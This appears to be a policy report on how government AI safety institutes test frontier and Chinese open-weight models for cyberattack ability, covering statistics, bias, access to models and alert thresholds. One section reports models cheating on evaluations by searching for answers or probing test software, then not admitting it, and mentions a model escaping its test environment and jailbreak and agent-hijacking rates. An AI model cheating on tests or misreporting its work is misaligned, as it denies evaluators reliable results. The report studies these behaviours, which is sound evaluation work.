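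ExploitBench is public, so models may have seen its questions before being tested. That could have inflated any model's score, including the American models' scores. NIST has begun a testing programme that uses data models cannot have seen, but it will initially focus on models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

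Tests on the simulated network also overstate the danger to a well-run company. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alerts. The designers built in a route for the attack, and the testers gave the model its initial access. An organisation with a competent security team may be much harder to attack than The Last Ones, though some hospitals and local councils don't have one.

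Safeguards distort the comparison between models. AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyberattack tasks. The gap of 44 percentage points is therefore between a Chinese model much as the public could use it and American models in a form very few people can use. For a criminal choosing a tool, the gap could be much smaller or even reversed. NIST had already warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

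### Models that cheat

Cheating normally makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published two days before the Kimi K3 assessment, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software to see whether it would reveal the answer. AISI doesn't claim that the models meant to deceive anyone.

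The institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five tried to cheat, and more capable models did not try more often. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 11% to 18%, far narrower than ten runs could give.

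The interval covers only the cheating that AISI detected. The institute used another language model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and checked this monitor against examples that people had found by hand. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

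AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those tests. This is only partly reassuring, because staff may not notice successful cheating. The checks also take time, and AISI says that pressure to work fast could make proper verification difficult. It notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

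For Kimi K3, any government statement about completed attacks depends on one run out of ten. If a reviewer found that the model had cheated in that run, the result would fall to none in ten, and the assessment's most alarming sentence would lose its support. An official with only an hour to check the draft should spend part of it asking who read that run's transcript. Cheating is plausible, because Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* describes a later test by a security company in which the model went online and found the solution. However, that doesn't show that it cheated on The Last Ones.

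Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can understate what the model can do, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The best response is to close the loophole and rerun the test. If there is no time for that, the testers should report how many runs they excluded.

### The dispute over open-weight models

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on tests of two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute described this gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If AISI underrates open-weight models, defenders have less time to prepare than the estimate suggests.

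AISI's testers did not pursue elicitation specific to these models, so it accepts that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the models' maximum capability. The dispute is over whether the underestimate is only slight.

Some evidence suggests that the error is larger. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that GLM 5.1, an earlier model in the same series, is a counterexample to the claim that a model trained on a rival's outputs must be worse than the rival.

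Other evidence supports AISI's findings. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran its own tests and placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6 and two other American models, but found it less reliable. The model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one. This is close to AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. AISI also raised the token limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, and the open models still matched the same closed models on the expanded set of 96 tasks. A tight token limit is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on short tasks.

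These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different skills. A model can be excellent at spotting a flaw in code but stall 11 steps into an attack. AISI acknowledges that it cannot tell whether such a stall comes from too little hacking skill or a weaker ability to carry out a long plan. If the problem is planning, better software around the model might fix it, and thousands of people can try to build that software once the model's parameters are public.

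Price is another reason for caution. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models. Because an attacker's budget is in dollars rather than tokens, they could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus.

AISI's word "slightly" looks reasonable for short tasks but is less well supported for long attacks. An experienced team could settle the question by working for the same time on an open model and a closed one, then publishing how much each improved. Until then, agencies should describe an open-weight model's score as the result of limited elicitation, not as the model's maximum. Institutes also use different methods. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models.

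### What the guidance asks for

Evaluators now have voluntary written guidance on much of this. In January 2026, NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued its first joint guidance, which builds on NIST's draft.

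NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators begin by writing down why they are running the test and exactly what it should measure. They should estimate in advance how many tasks they need, run each task several times, and report the uncertainty in the results. They should also record the model's version and provider, its settings, and whether its safeguards were on. To catch problems with how the model is hosted, they can compare a few early results with the developer's own scores. If a language model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades.

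Testers who fit their elicitation prompts to the tasks used for the final score will overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends experimenting on two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score.

This advice is hard to follow with a small benchmark. A fifth to a third of ExploitBench is eight to 13 tasks. A model that failed all of them could still have a true success rate as high as about 37% with eight tasks, or 25% with 13. An agency with 41 tasks therefore has to choose between careful tuning and a precise result. NAAIMES accepts that its percentages are rules of thumb. It is better to tune on a different set of similar tasks.

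The guidance leaves a large gap for anyone preparing an official assessment because it doesn't cover how to interpret results, test how well safeguards hold, or study how much a model helps human users. Many of its practices apply to AI agents, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for the special problems of testing them, so it does not fully cover a test like The Last Ones. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

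Two members of the network have published advice that partly fills the gap. France's institute recommends first identifying which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish their purpose and methods as fully as possible, but withhold details that would help an attacker or spoil the test.

By these standards, the Kimi K3 assessment was good for a week's work. AISI and CAISI labelled it preliminary, showed confidence intervals, gave the token limit, disclosed that the American models' safeguards were off and listed the ways in which the simulated network is unrealistic. But, as Shen noticed, they did not name the American models behind the 76.2% average, so an outsider cannot tell how many there were or repeat the comparison. Listing the names would have taken little time. They also did not say how much elicitation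 Kimi K3 received. More detailed reports take longer. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which came out about a month after that model's release, is 21 pages long and has appendices on the benchmarks, set-up and statistics.

### From a result to a sentence

A sentence misreports a test when it changes something the test held fixed. For instance, Semafor wrote that Kimi K3 was far behind the top models at *finding* vulnerabilities, but ExploitBench supplies the vulnerability and tests whether the model can exploit it. Other common errors are generalizing from one network to all networks, applying results from a model without safeguards to the public version, and writing "cannot" when the test showed only "did not".

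Generalizing from one model to a whole country's industry is also risky. Three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, another Chinese company, Z.ai, reported that only two of the models it had tested on ExploitBench, both American, scored higher than its GLM-5.3. The results were Z.ai's own, and it had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even so, an official who had used the Kimi K3 assessment to reassure the public about Chinese models in general would have had to revise the statement within a month.

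NIST's main claim is that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. These conditions closely match the test, although the plural "systems" goes beyond the single simulated network that NIST used.

A more cautious version might read: "In preliminary tests, we gave Kimi K3 initial access to one simulated, undefended company network, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most reliable models we have tested completed it in six or seven of ten. We did not test Kimi K3 against active defenders, and more effort to elicit its abilities might improve its results." An official could sign this without adding a probability word such as "likely", which would need its own definition and evidence.

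The table applies the same checks to other claims someone might draw from the assessment. It assumes that the one complete attack was genuine.

| Claim about Kimi K3 | Support from the tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can complete The Last Ones without human help | Supported | One genuine success is enough to show that it can |
| It did worse than the leading US models on ExploitBench | Supported | 32.2% against 76.2%, and no full exploits against an average of 20 |
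| Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the cyberattack tasks | Supported | The testers observed this directly |
| It can attack small, poorly defended company networks | Partly supported | It succeeded once, on one simulated network, with initial access |
| It completes such attacks about 10% of the time | Partly supported | This is the best estimate for one network, but the interval is 0.3% to 45% |
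| Its overall cyber ability is well below that of the leading US models | Partly supported | Both tests point this way, but its overall score comes from one benchmark and weak elicitation may have lowered it |
| It cannot produce a full exploit | Not supported | Failing 41 tasks is compatible with a success rate near 9% on similar tasks, and better elicitation might help |
| It is less useful to criminals than the public versions of US models | Not supported | The US models had their system-level safeguards switched off |
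| It is worse than US models at finding new vulnerabilities | Not supported | ExploitBench supplies the vulnerabilities |
| It could break into a well-defended company | Not supported | The network had no defenders, and the testers provided initial access |
| Chinese models pose little cyber risk | Not supported | The assessment covered only two Chinese models, and stronger ones can follow within weeks |

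## Keeping politics and commercial interest out of the assessment

An assessment can be slanted even if every sentence accurately reports the agency's test results, because the agency also chooses which tests to run, which models to compare, how to measure cost, what to put in the headline and when to publish. The American center's evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, contain examples of these problems and of ways to avoid them.

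The center was not neutral. It is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, and NIST calls it a key part of the agency's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the center published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.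 Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, on a test that iHLS describes as 190 questions about Chinese history and politics.

Nobody has shown these figures to be wrong, but some support weaker conclusions than a reader might think. The release gives both rates for jailbreaking but only the ratio for hijacked agents. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company choosing a model would want to know which.

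The release also claims that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models", based on one American model that cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's smaller model. The figure therefore doesn't help a customer choose between DeepSeek and the full GPT-5.

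CAISI's test of political narratives covered only the Chinese government's. The results are useful to a buyer who worries about Chinese censorship, but they can't show that American models are neutral, because CAISI didn't test them for claims that favour Washington. Results also depend on the language of the test. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later in 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI reported both figures, but an agency could make the same model look heavily or lightly censored by reporting only one.

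NIST's e-mail bulletin contained the release's headline and one sentence, which said that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The full release reported further down that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. Both statements can be true, but many readers saw only the first because they didn't click through to the full release.

Another problem was that the tests did not include DeepSeek's new V3.2 model, as Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out. The agency could not have run 19 benchmarks on a model that had only just come out, but it could have mentioned in its press release that a newer model existed.

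The clearest political content was a statement by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, which filled the second paragraph, ahead of the detailed findings. He said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the center had tested three models from one Chinese company, and those results are not evidence about French or Canadian models. His argument doesn't depend on the test scores either, since relying on a Chinese supplier would be at least as worrying if DeepSeek had beaten GPT-5. By placing the argument among the findings, the department made it look as if 19 benchmarks supported it, and gave sceptics a reason to distrust the benchmarks. The center's later reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 included no comment from a minister.

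### How the center calculated an eight-month lag

In May 2026 the center reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was "about 8 months" behind the leading American models. It calculated this using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. The AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is a logistic function of the difference:

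*p* = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

The center estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulties of tasks from 16 benchmarks by finding the values that best fitted the record of which models had solved which tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have 61%, and if V4 Pro has 90%, GPT-5.5 should have 99%. The same gap in ability therefore matters a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

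The gap between two models can also look small in a benchmark's average score. Suppose V4 Pro has a 1% chance of success on each of half the tasks in a benchmark and a 90% chance on each of the rest, for an average score of about 46%. If GPT-5.5's odds of success were 14 times as high on every task, it would still average only about 56%. An official who wrote that GPT-5.5 was "14 times better" would badly mislead readers who then looked at the benchmark scores.

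CAISI gave each score a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, give or take about 40, so the odds are between 11 and 18 times better.

The center converted the score into a lag in months by finding when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. If the best American score rose from about 800 to 1260 in those eight months, it rose by nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would change the lag by only about two weeks, far less than the choice of tests would.

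### The dispute over the tests

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek had a commercial interest in showing a short lag, and it chose its own benchmarks. But the center's estimate also depends heavily on a few tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on three of the center's nine benchmarks, the ones for cyberattack puzzles, abstract reasoning and software engineering. On the other six, it trailed by zero to seven points, or four on average.

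Outsiders cannot fully check those three results. The abstract reasoning questions are not public, and neither is PortBench, a software test that the center built and had not yet described in detail. The center estimated V4 Pro's score on the third benchmark, the cyber puzzles, from a subset of the tasks. It also gave five subject areas equal weight, so the one abstract reasoning test that V4 Pro took counted as much as three mathematics tests combined.

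Private tests are useful because a model that does much worse on questions it cannot have seen in training may have less general ability than its public scores suggest. But keeping the tests secret also stops critics from checking whether they are fair. An agency could address this by letting another country's institute run the tests and publish whether it gets the same scores.

CAISI's first answer to the suspicion of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. This would stop it from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but not from choosing tests on which Chinese models usually do badly. Outsiders also have to take the commitment on trust unless CAISI published the list beforehand. The benchmarks also change between assessments, and CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds ExploitBench and has no results for abstract reasoning.

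The center also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. This is good evidence that it installed V4 Pro properly, but weaker evidence that it got the model's best performance on long software tasks. The center's margins of error are useful but cover only the tests it chose.

Cost comparisons depend even more on the choice of model. The center excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had performed similarly on its short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An agency could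 truthfully describe V4 Pro as up to 41% more expensive than one American model or about 45 times cheaper than another. It should report both comparisons and disclose that neither includes the cost of failed attempts.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that the center likely has a political agenda. It notes that the center's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. The difference is worth explaining, but it is weak evidence of bias because the chart and the index use different tests and scales. Even on one scale, a gap can widen in points while staying the same in months. If American models improve by 30 points a month and later by 60, a constant lag of eight months grows from 240 points to 480.

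The center has also published findings that were unwelcome to its own government. It listed V4 Pro's low cost among its key findings, seven months after promoting the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek's earlier models. In July it reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. It also printed Z.ai's claims beside its own results.

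The July report still favours American models in one way. As with Kimi K3, the center measured American models' capabilities with system-level safeguards off, but it turned the safeguards on to measure their safety. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but no user gets both the capabilities measured without safeguards and the safety measured with them. A summary that calls American models both more capable and safer should state that the two results come from different configurations.

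### Other measures of the lag

Estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the leading models range from two months to more than seven. The table shows the estimates for two Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Source and test | Closest older model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, its own choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
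| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subject areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated company network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

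Most of the disagreement disappears when the estimates cover the same model and skill. The British and American institutes used different cyber tests on GLM-5.2, and both matched it with Opus 4.6. The center's longer estimate for the same model also covers other subjects. A power company preparing for attacks needs the cyber estimate, while an official reviewing export controls on computer chips may need the overall one.

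Even a careful headline can leave out a relevant result. AISI's headline gave a lag of four to seven months for both models, but on the simulated network V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore longer than seven months.

An estimate of China's lag in AI can favour either China or Washington, whether the lag is short or long. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) argued that DeepSeek was a serious threat, and quoted an American AI executive who put the US lead at "closer to three months". Five months later Lutnick cited a wide gap as proof that American AI dominated. Because politicians can use either number, an agency should state which models and skills its estimate covers.

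### Who decides what the agency can test

The center downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, as it can with any open-weight model. It can pay for access to the public version of a closed model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test the model before release or without safeguards. The center can publish whatever it finds about Chinese open-weight models, but some of what it learns about American models may stay private because the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Anyone who counts published flaws could therefore wrongly conclude that Chinese models have more flaws.

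A developer may also influence the wording of an assessment, since the agency will want access to the developer's next model. There is no clear sign that this has softened AISI's reports, which describe cheating by American models and the simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting softened wording. Agencies should publish the main terms of their access agreements, including whether the developer sees a draft and whether it can delay publication or demand cuts. They can do this while keeping trade secrets and attack details confidential.

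Allied governments can restrict access too. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had been unable to test an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

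On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an unnamed official saying this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

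The stated reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, which is plausible for models that are good at finding security flaws. But a government with this power could also delay an embarrassing result about one of its own companies, and outsiders would struggle to tell which motive was behind a delay.

The restriction may have been brief. In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name all of them. The Indian Express reported that, when asked about access, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

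When an institute cannot test the strongest model, its rankings understate how far ahead the leader is. Readers may also take the lack of a report as a sign that the model is safe. An institute could prevent both errors by listing the models it requested but did not receive.

### Germany's warning about Kaspersky

The German cyber-security office, the BSI, has faced a longer dispute over whether a warning was political. On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it advised people to replace antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. German law allowed the BSI to warn when there were "sufficient indications" of a danger to IT security, even without proof of an attack. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI had issued the warning without proof of a concrete threat.

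Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects. BSI (2022) reasoned that a Russian company could carry out attacks itself, be forced to by the Russian state, or be used without its knowledge to attack its customers. The BSI did not ban the software and advised users to make their own assessment.

Kaspersky asked the courts for an urgent order against the warning and lost twice. In April 2022 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster held that the warning was proportionate and "not politically motivated", according to the court's press release as translated in BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. That finding is not conclusive. The Federal Constitutional Court later declined to hear the case, and its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) notes that the Cologne court had made only a summary examination and that the main case remained undecided. By February 2026 Kaspersky had still not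 brought a main case, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*.

Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk and *Der Spiegel* later obtained probably about 370 pages of internal files. BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* reports that the BSI began considering what to do about Russian antivirus products barely a week after the invasion. An IT security lawyer concluded that officials had decided on the warning first and then worked with the Interior Ministry to find arguments for it, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*.

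The order of events is suspicious but doesn't prove that the warning was politically motivated. The invasion had suddenly changed the risk, and officials often form a reasonable view before they write down their reasons. Heise online reports that nobody has substantiated the suspicion of political motives, even though the BSI coordinated closely with the ministry, and that other critics thought the warning came far too late. The files would be more damaging if they showed that the BSI had ignored evidence against the warning or would have issued it whatever it found.

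It is easier to examine whether an agency treats similar companies equally. Members of the German parliament asked why federal authorities had warned about Kaspersky but not about Protelion, a security company with Russian links. The government replied that it had not been necessary to investigate Protelion's product more deeply, partly because the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had no information that the federal administration planned to use it. This difference is relevant because a warning about widely used software protects more people, but it would be a poor reason if the BSI had never checked who used the product.

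An agency may also want to protect its own reputation. In January 2026, Jochen Michels, a Kaspersky lobbyist, wrote to the BSI and members of parliament to demand that the agency remove the warning. In *Kaspersky-Warnung*, Michels quotes minutes of a BSI leadership meeting the previous month, where a department head argued that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason. He also claims that the department responsible had recommended removing it. Michels has an obvious interest, and the minutes he quotes also record the vice-president's view that the grounds for the warning still applied. But whether withdrawal would embarrass the BSI has no bearing on whether the software is dangerous.

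The BSI was more open about its reasoning than Lutnick was in the DeepSeek release. It gave the manufacturer's country as the reason for its warning, so readers could judge that argument. An AI agency that worries about Chinese law or influence should also state that concern openly instead of relying on test scores to make the point.

### Checks for outsiders

Outsiders can test an assessment for slant without access to internal files by changing the agency's choices and checking whether its conclusion still holds. The claim that V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 holds up well, because V4 Pro scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks and tied on the other. The claim that it is eight months behind is less robust, since most of the gap comes from three tests. Outsiders should also look for a dated list of tests that the agency published before it had results.

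The best way to check for equal treatment is to imagine the same result for a domestic model. Would the center have tested whether an American model repeated its own government's talking points, and would it have put that finding in the headline? It also helps to look for past reports that embarrassed the agency's own government or a company it depends on, because a real example is better evidence than the agency's assurance.

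A pattern of choices that favour the same companies is stronger evidence of bias than any single choice. Suppose an assessment involved six independent choices, each of which could reasonably have gone either way. If the agency were indifferent to who benefited, all six would favour the domestic companies in only about one in 64 such assessments. In practice the choices are rarely independent, so such a pattern is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove bias.

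Ministers' comments are the easiest problem to fix. Ministers are entitled to argue for a policy, but they should do so in a separate document published after the agency's findings. The agency should also write its own headline and summary, because many readers will see nothing else.

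## How much evidence an alert needs

Test results rarely prove that an AI model is dangerous, so an agency needs an alert threshold, the probability of danger above which an alert does more good than harm. Weather forecasters can calculate one with a simple method called the cost-loss model, which goes back to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström.

### The cost-loss model

Suppose a council must decide each winter evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs *C*, and ice on untreated roads causes a loss *L*. If the probability of ice is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the council should grit when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, cites studies that put this ratio at 0.125 for gritting roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft. A council with a ratio of 0.125 should grit whenever the chance of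 ice exceeds 12.5%, even though no ice will form on many of those nights.

Grit protects the whole road, but an alert rarely prevents the whole loss, because some readers ignore it and others act too late. Let *e* be the share of the loss that the alert averts, and let *C* include everything people spend on following it. With an alert, the expected cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Without one, it is *pL*. The agency should therefore issue the alert when

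*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

An alert that few people can act on has a small *e*, so it needs stronger evidence. This is a problem for alerts about open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

### The cost of crying wolf

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the model to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stopped listening long before that.

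The simplest way to allow for this is to charge each false alarm an extra cost *K*, for the harm done when people ignore later warnings. The expected cost of an alert becomes *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*K*, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *K*)/(*eL* + *K*)

Richardson's general formula, which allows a different cost for each combination of action and outcome, gives the same result. A larger *K* always raises the threshold, as long as the alert is worth issuing when the danger is certain.

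Roulston and Smith replace the fixed charge with an assumption that the share of people who obey warnings equals the probability threshold at which the forecaster issues them. A forecaster who warns at 10% persuades only 10% of people. If protection costs almost nothing and all forecast probabilities are equally common, warning at a threshold *t* averts a loss proportional to *t*(1 − *t*²). Raising *t* persuades more people but misses more events. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the standard cost-loss model would put it near zero. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, used a similar threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather.

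The 58% figure depends on convenient assumptions. When severe events were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold above *C*/*L* reduced costs by less than 5%. *K* may also vary each time. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a penalty for declining trust as false alarms repeat. Past false alarms are the main evidence on how large *K* is.

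*K* should not include the agency's own embarrassment. In *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) wrote two hypothetical tables of losses from heavy rain in Devon, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster worried about reputation. A red warning followed by very little rain counted as a loss of 25 points for the member of the public and 70 for the forecaster. Given the same forecasts, the public's table led to red warnings for the three heaviest of eight forecast categories, while the forecaster's table never led to one.

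The Met Office's own rule behaved much like the forecaster's and produced one red warning all winter. This doesn't prove that the rule was too cautious, because the researchers chose the loss figures. But an agency that keeps its loss estimates private could protect itself rather than its readers without anyone noticing. Economou and colleagues argue that an agency is "on shaky ground" if it cannot quantify the losses and let outsiders examine them.

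### An invented case

All the figures in this example are invented. A company releases an AI agent that may have a flaw letting outsiders take control of it. If the agent has the flaw, it will cause £400m of harm. Before testing, the agency puts the chance of the flaw at 5%, based on experience with similar agents. The agency's quick test flags 80% of agents with the flaw and 20% of agents without it, and it flags this one.

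Out of 1,000 such agents, 50 would be dangerous and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 190 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged agents would be dangerous, so a flagged agent has a 17.4% chance of being dangerous.

The agency could advise users to limit what the agent can access and to check its logs. Following this advice would cost users £10m, and would avert £100m of harm if the agent is dangerous, so the advice is worth publishing if the chance of danger is above 10%. Here the chance is 17.4%, so the agency should publish the advice even though the agent is probably safe. The expected benefit, after subtracting the cost to users, is £7.4m.

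Alternatively, the agency could ask everyone to suspend use of the agent. This would avert £320m in losses if the risk is real, but it would cost £200m either way because many firms rely on the agent. The threshold is therefore 62.5%. At 17.4%, the request would lose £144m on average, so the agency should not make it.

These answers leave out any lasting damage from false alarms. If each false alarm does £20m of damage to the agency's credibility (*K*), the threshold for the advice rises to (10 + 20)/(100 + 20), or 25%, and the agency should hold it back. Two officials may therefore agree about the test and the danger but disagree about publishing because they put different values on *K*.

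### Whether to wait for a second test

The agency can also wait for more evidence. In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) study an organiser who can cancel Saturday's event on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel then. On Thursday the organiser needs to estimate how likely they are to cancel after seeing Friday's forecast, and how likely bad weather is if they don't. If cancelling costs the same on both days, the organiser should always wait.

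An agency faces a similar choice, except that delay usually makes an alert less effective instead of more expensive. Suppose it can run a second test that is as accurate as the quick one and whose mistakes are independent of the quick one's. After a first positive result, the second test has a 30.4% chance of also being positive. That would raise the probability of danger to 45.7%, and the agency would publish the advice. A negative result would return the probability to 5%, and the agency would stay silent.

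If delay did no harm and *K* were zero, waiting would be worth 0.304 × (£45.7m − £10m), or £10.9m. This is £3.5m more than publishing immediately, mainly because users of safe agents would usually avoid the cost of the advice. If delay forfeits a share *d* of the £100m benefit, waiting is worth about £13.9m × (1 − *d*) − £3.0m, which is more than publishing immediately only if *d* is less than 25%.

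If each false alarm does £20m of damage to the agency's credibility (*K* = £20m), publishing immediately does more harm than good, so the alternative to waiting is to drop the matter. Waiting is then worth about £13.9m × (1 − *d*) − £6.3m, which is positive until *d* reaches about 54%. If the harm would occur evenly over 20 days, the agency should wait up to five days for the second result when false alarms do not damage its credibility, and up to nearly 11 days when each does £20m of damage.

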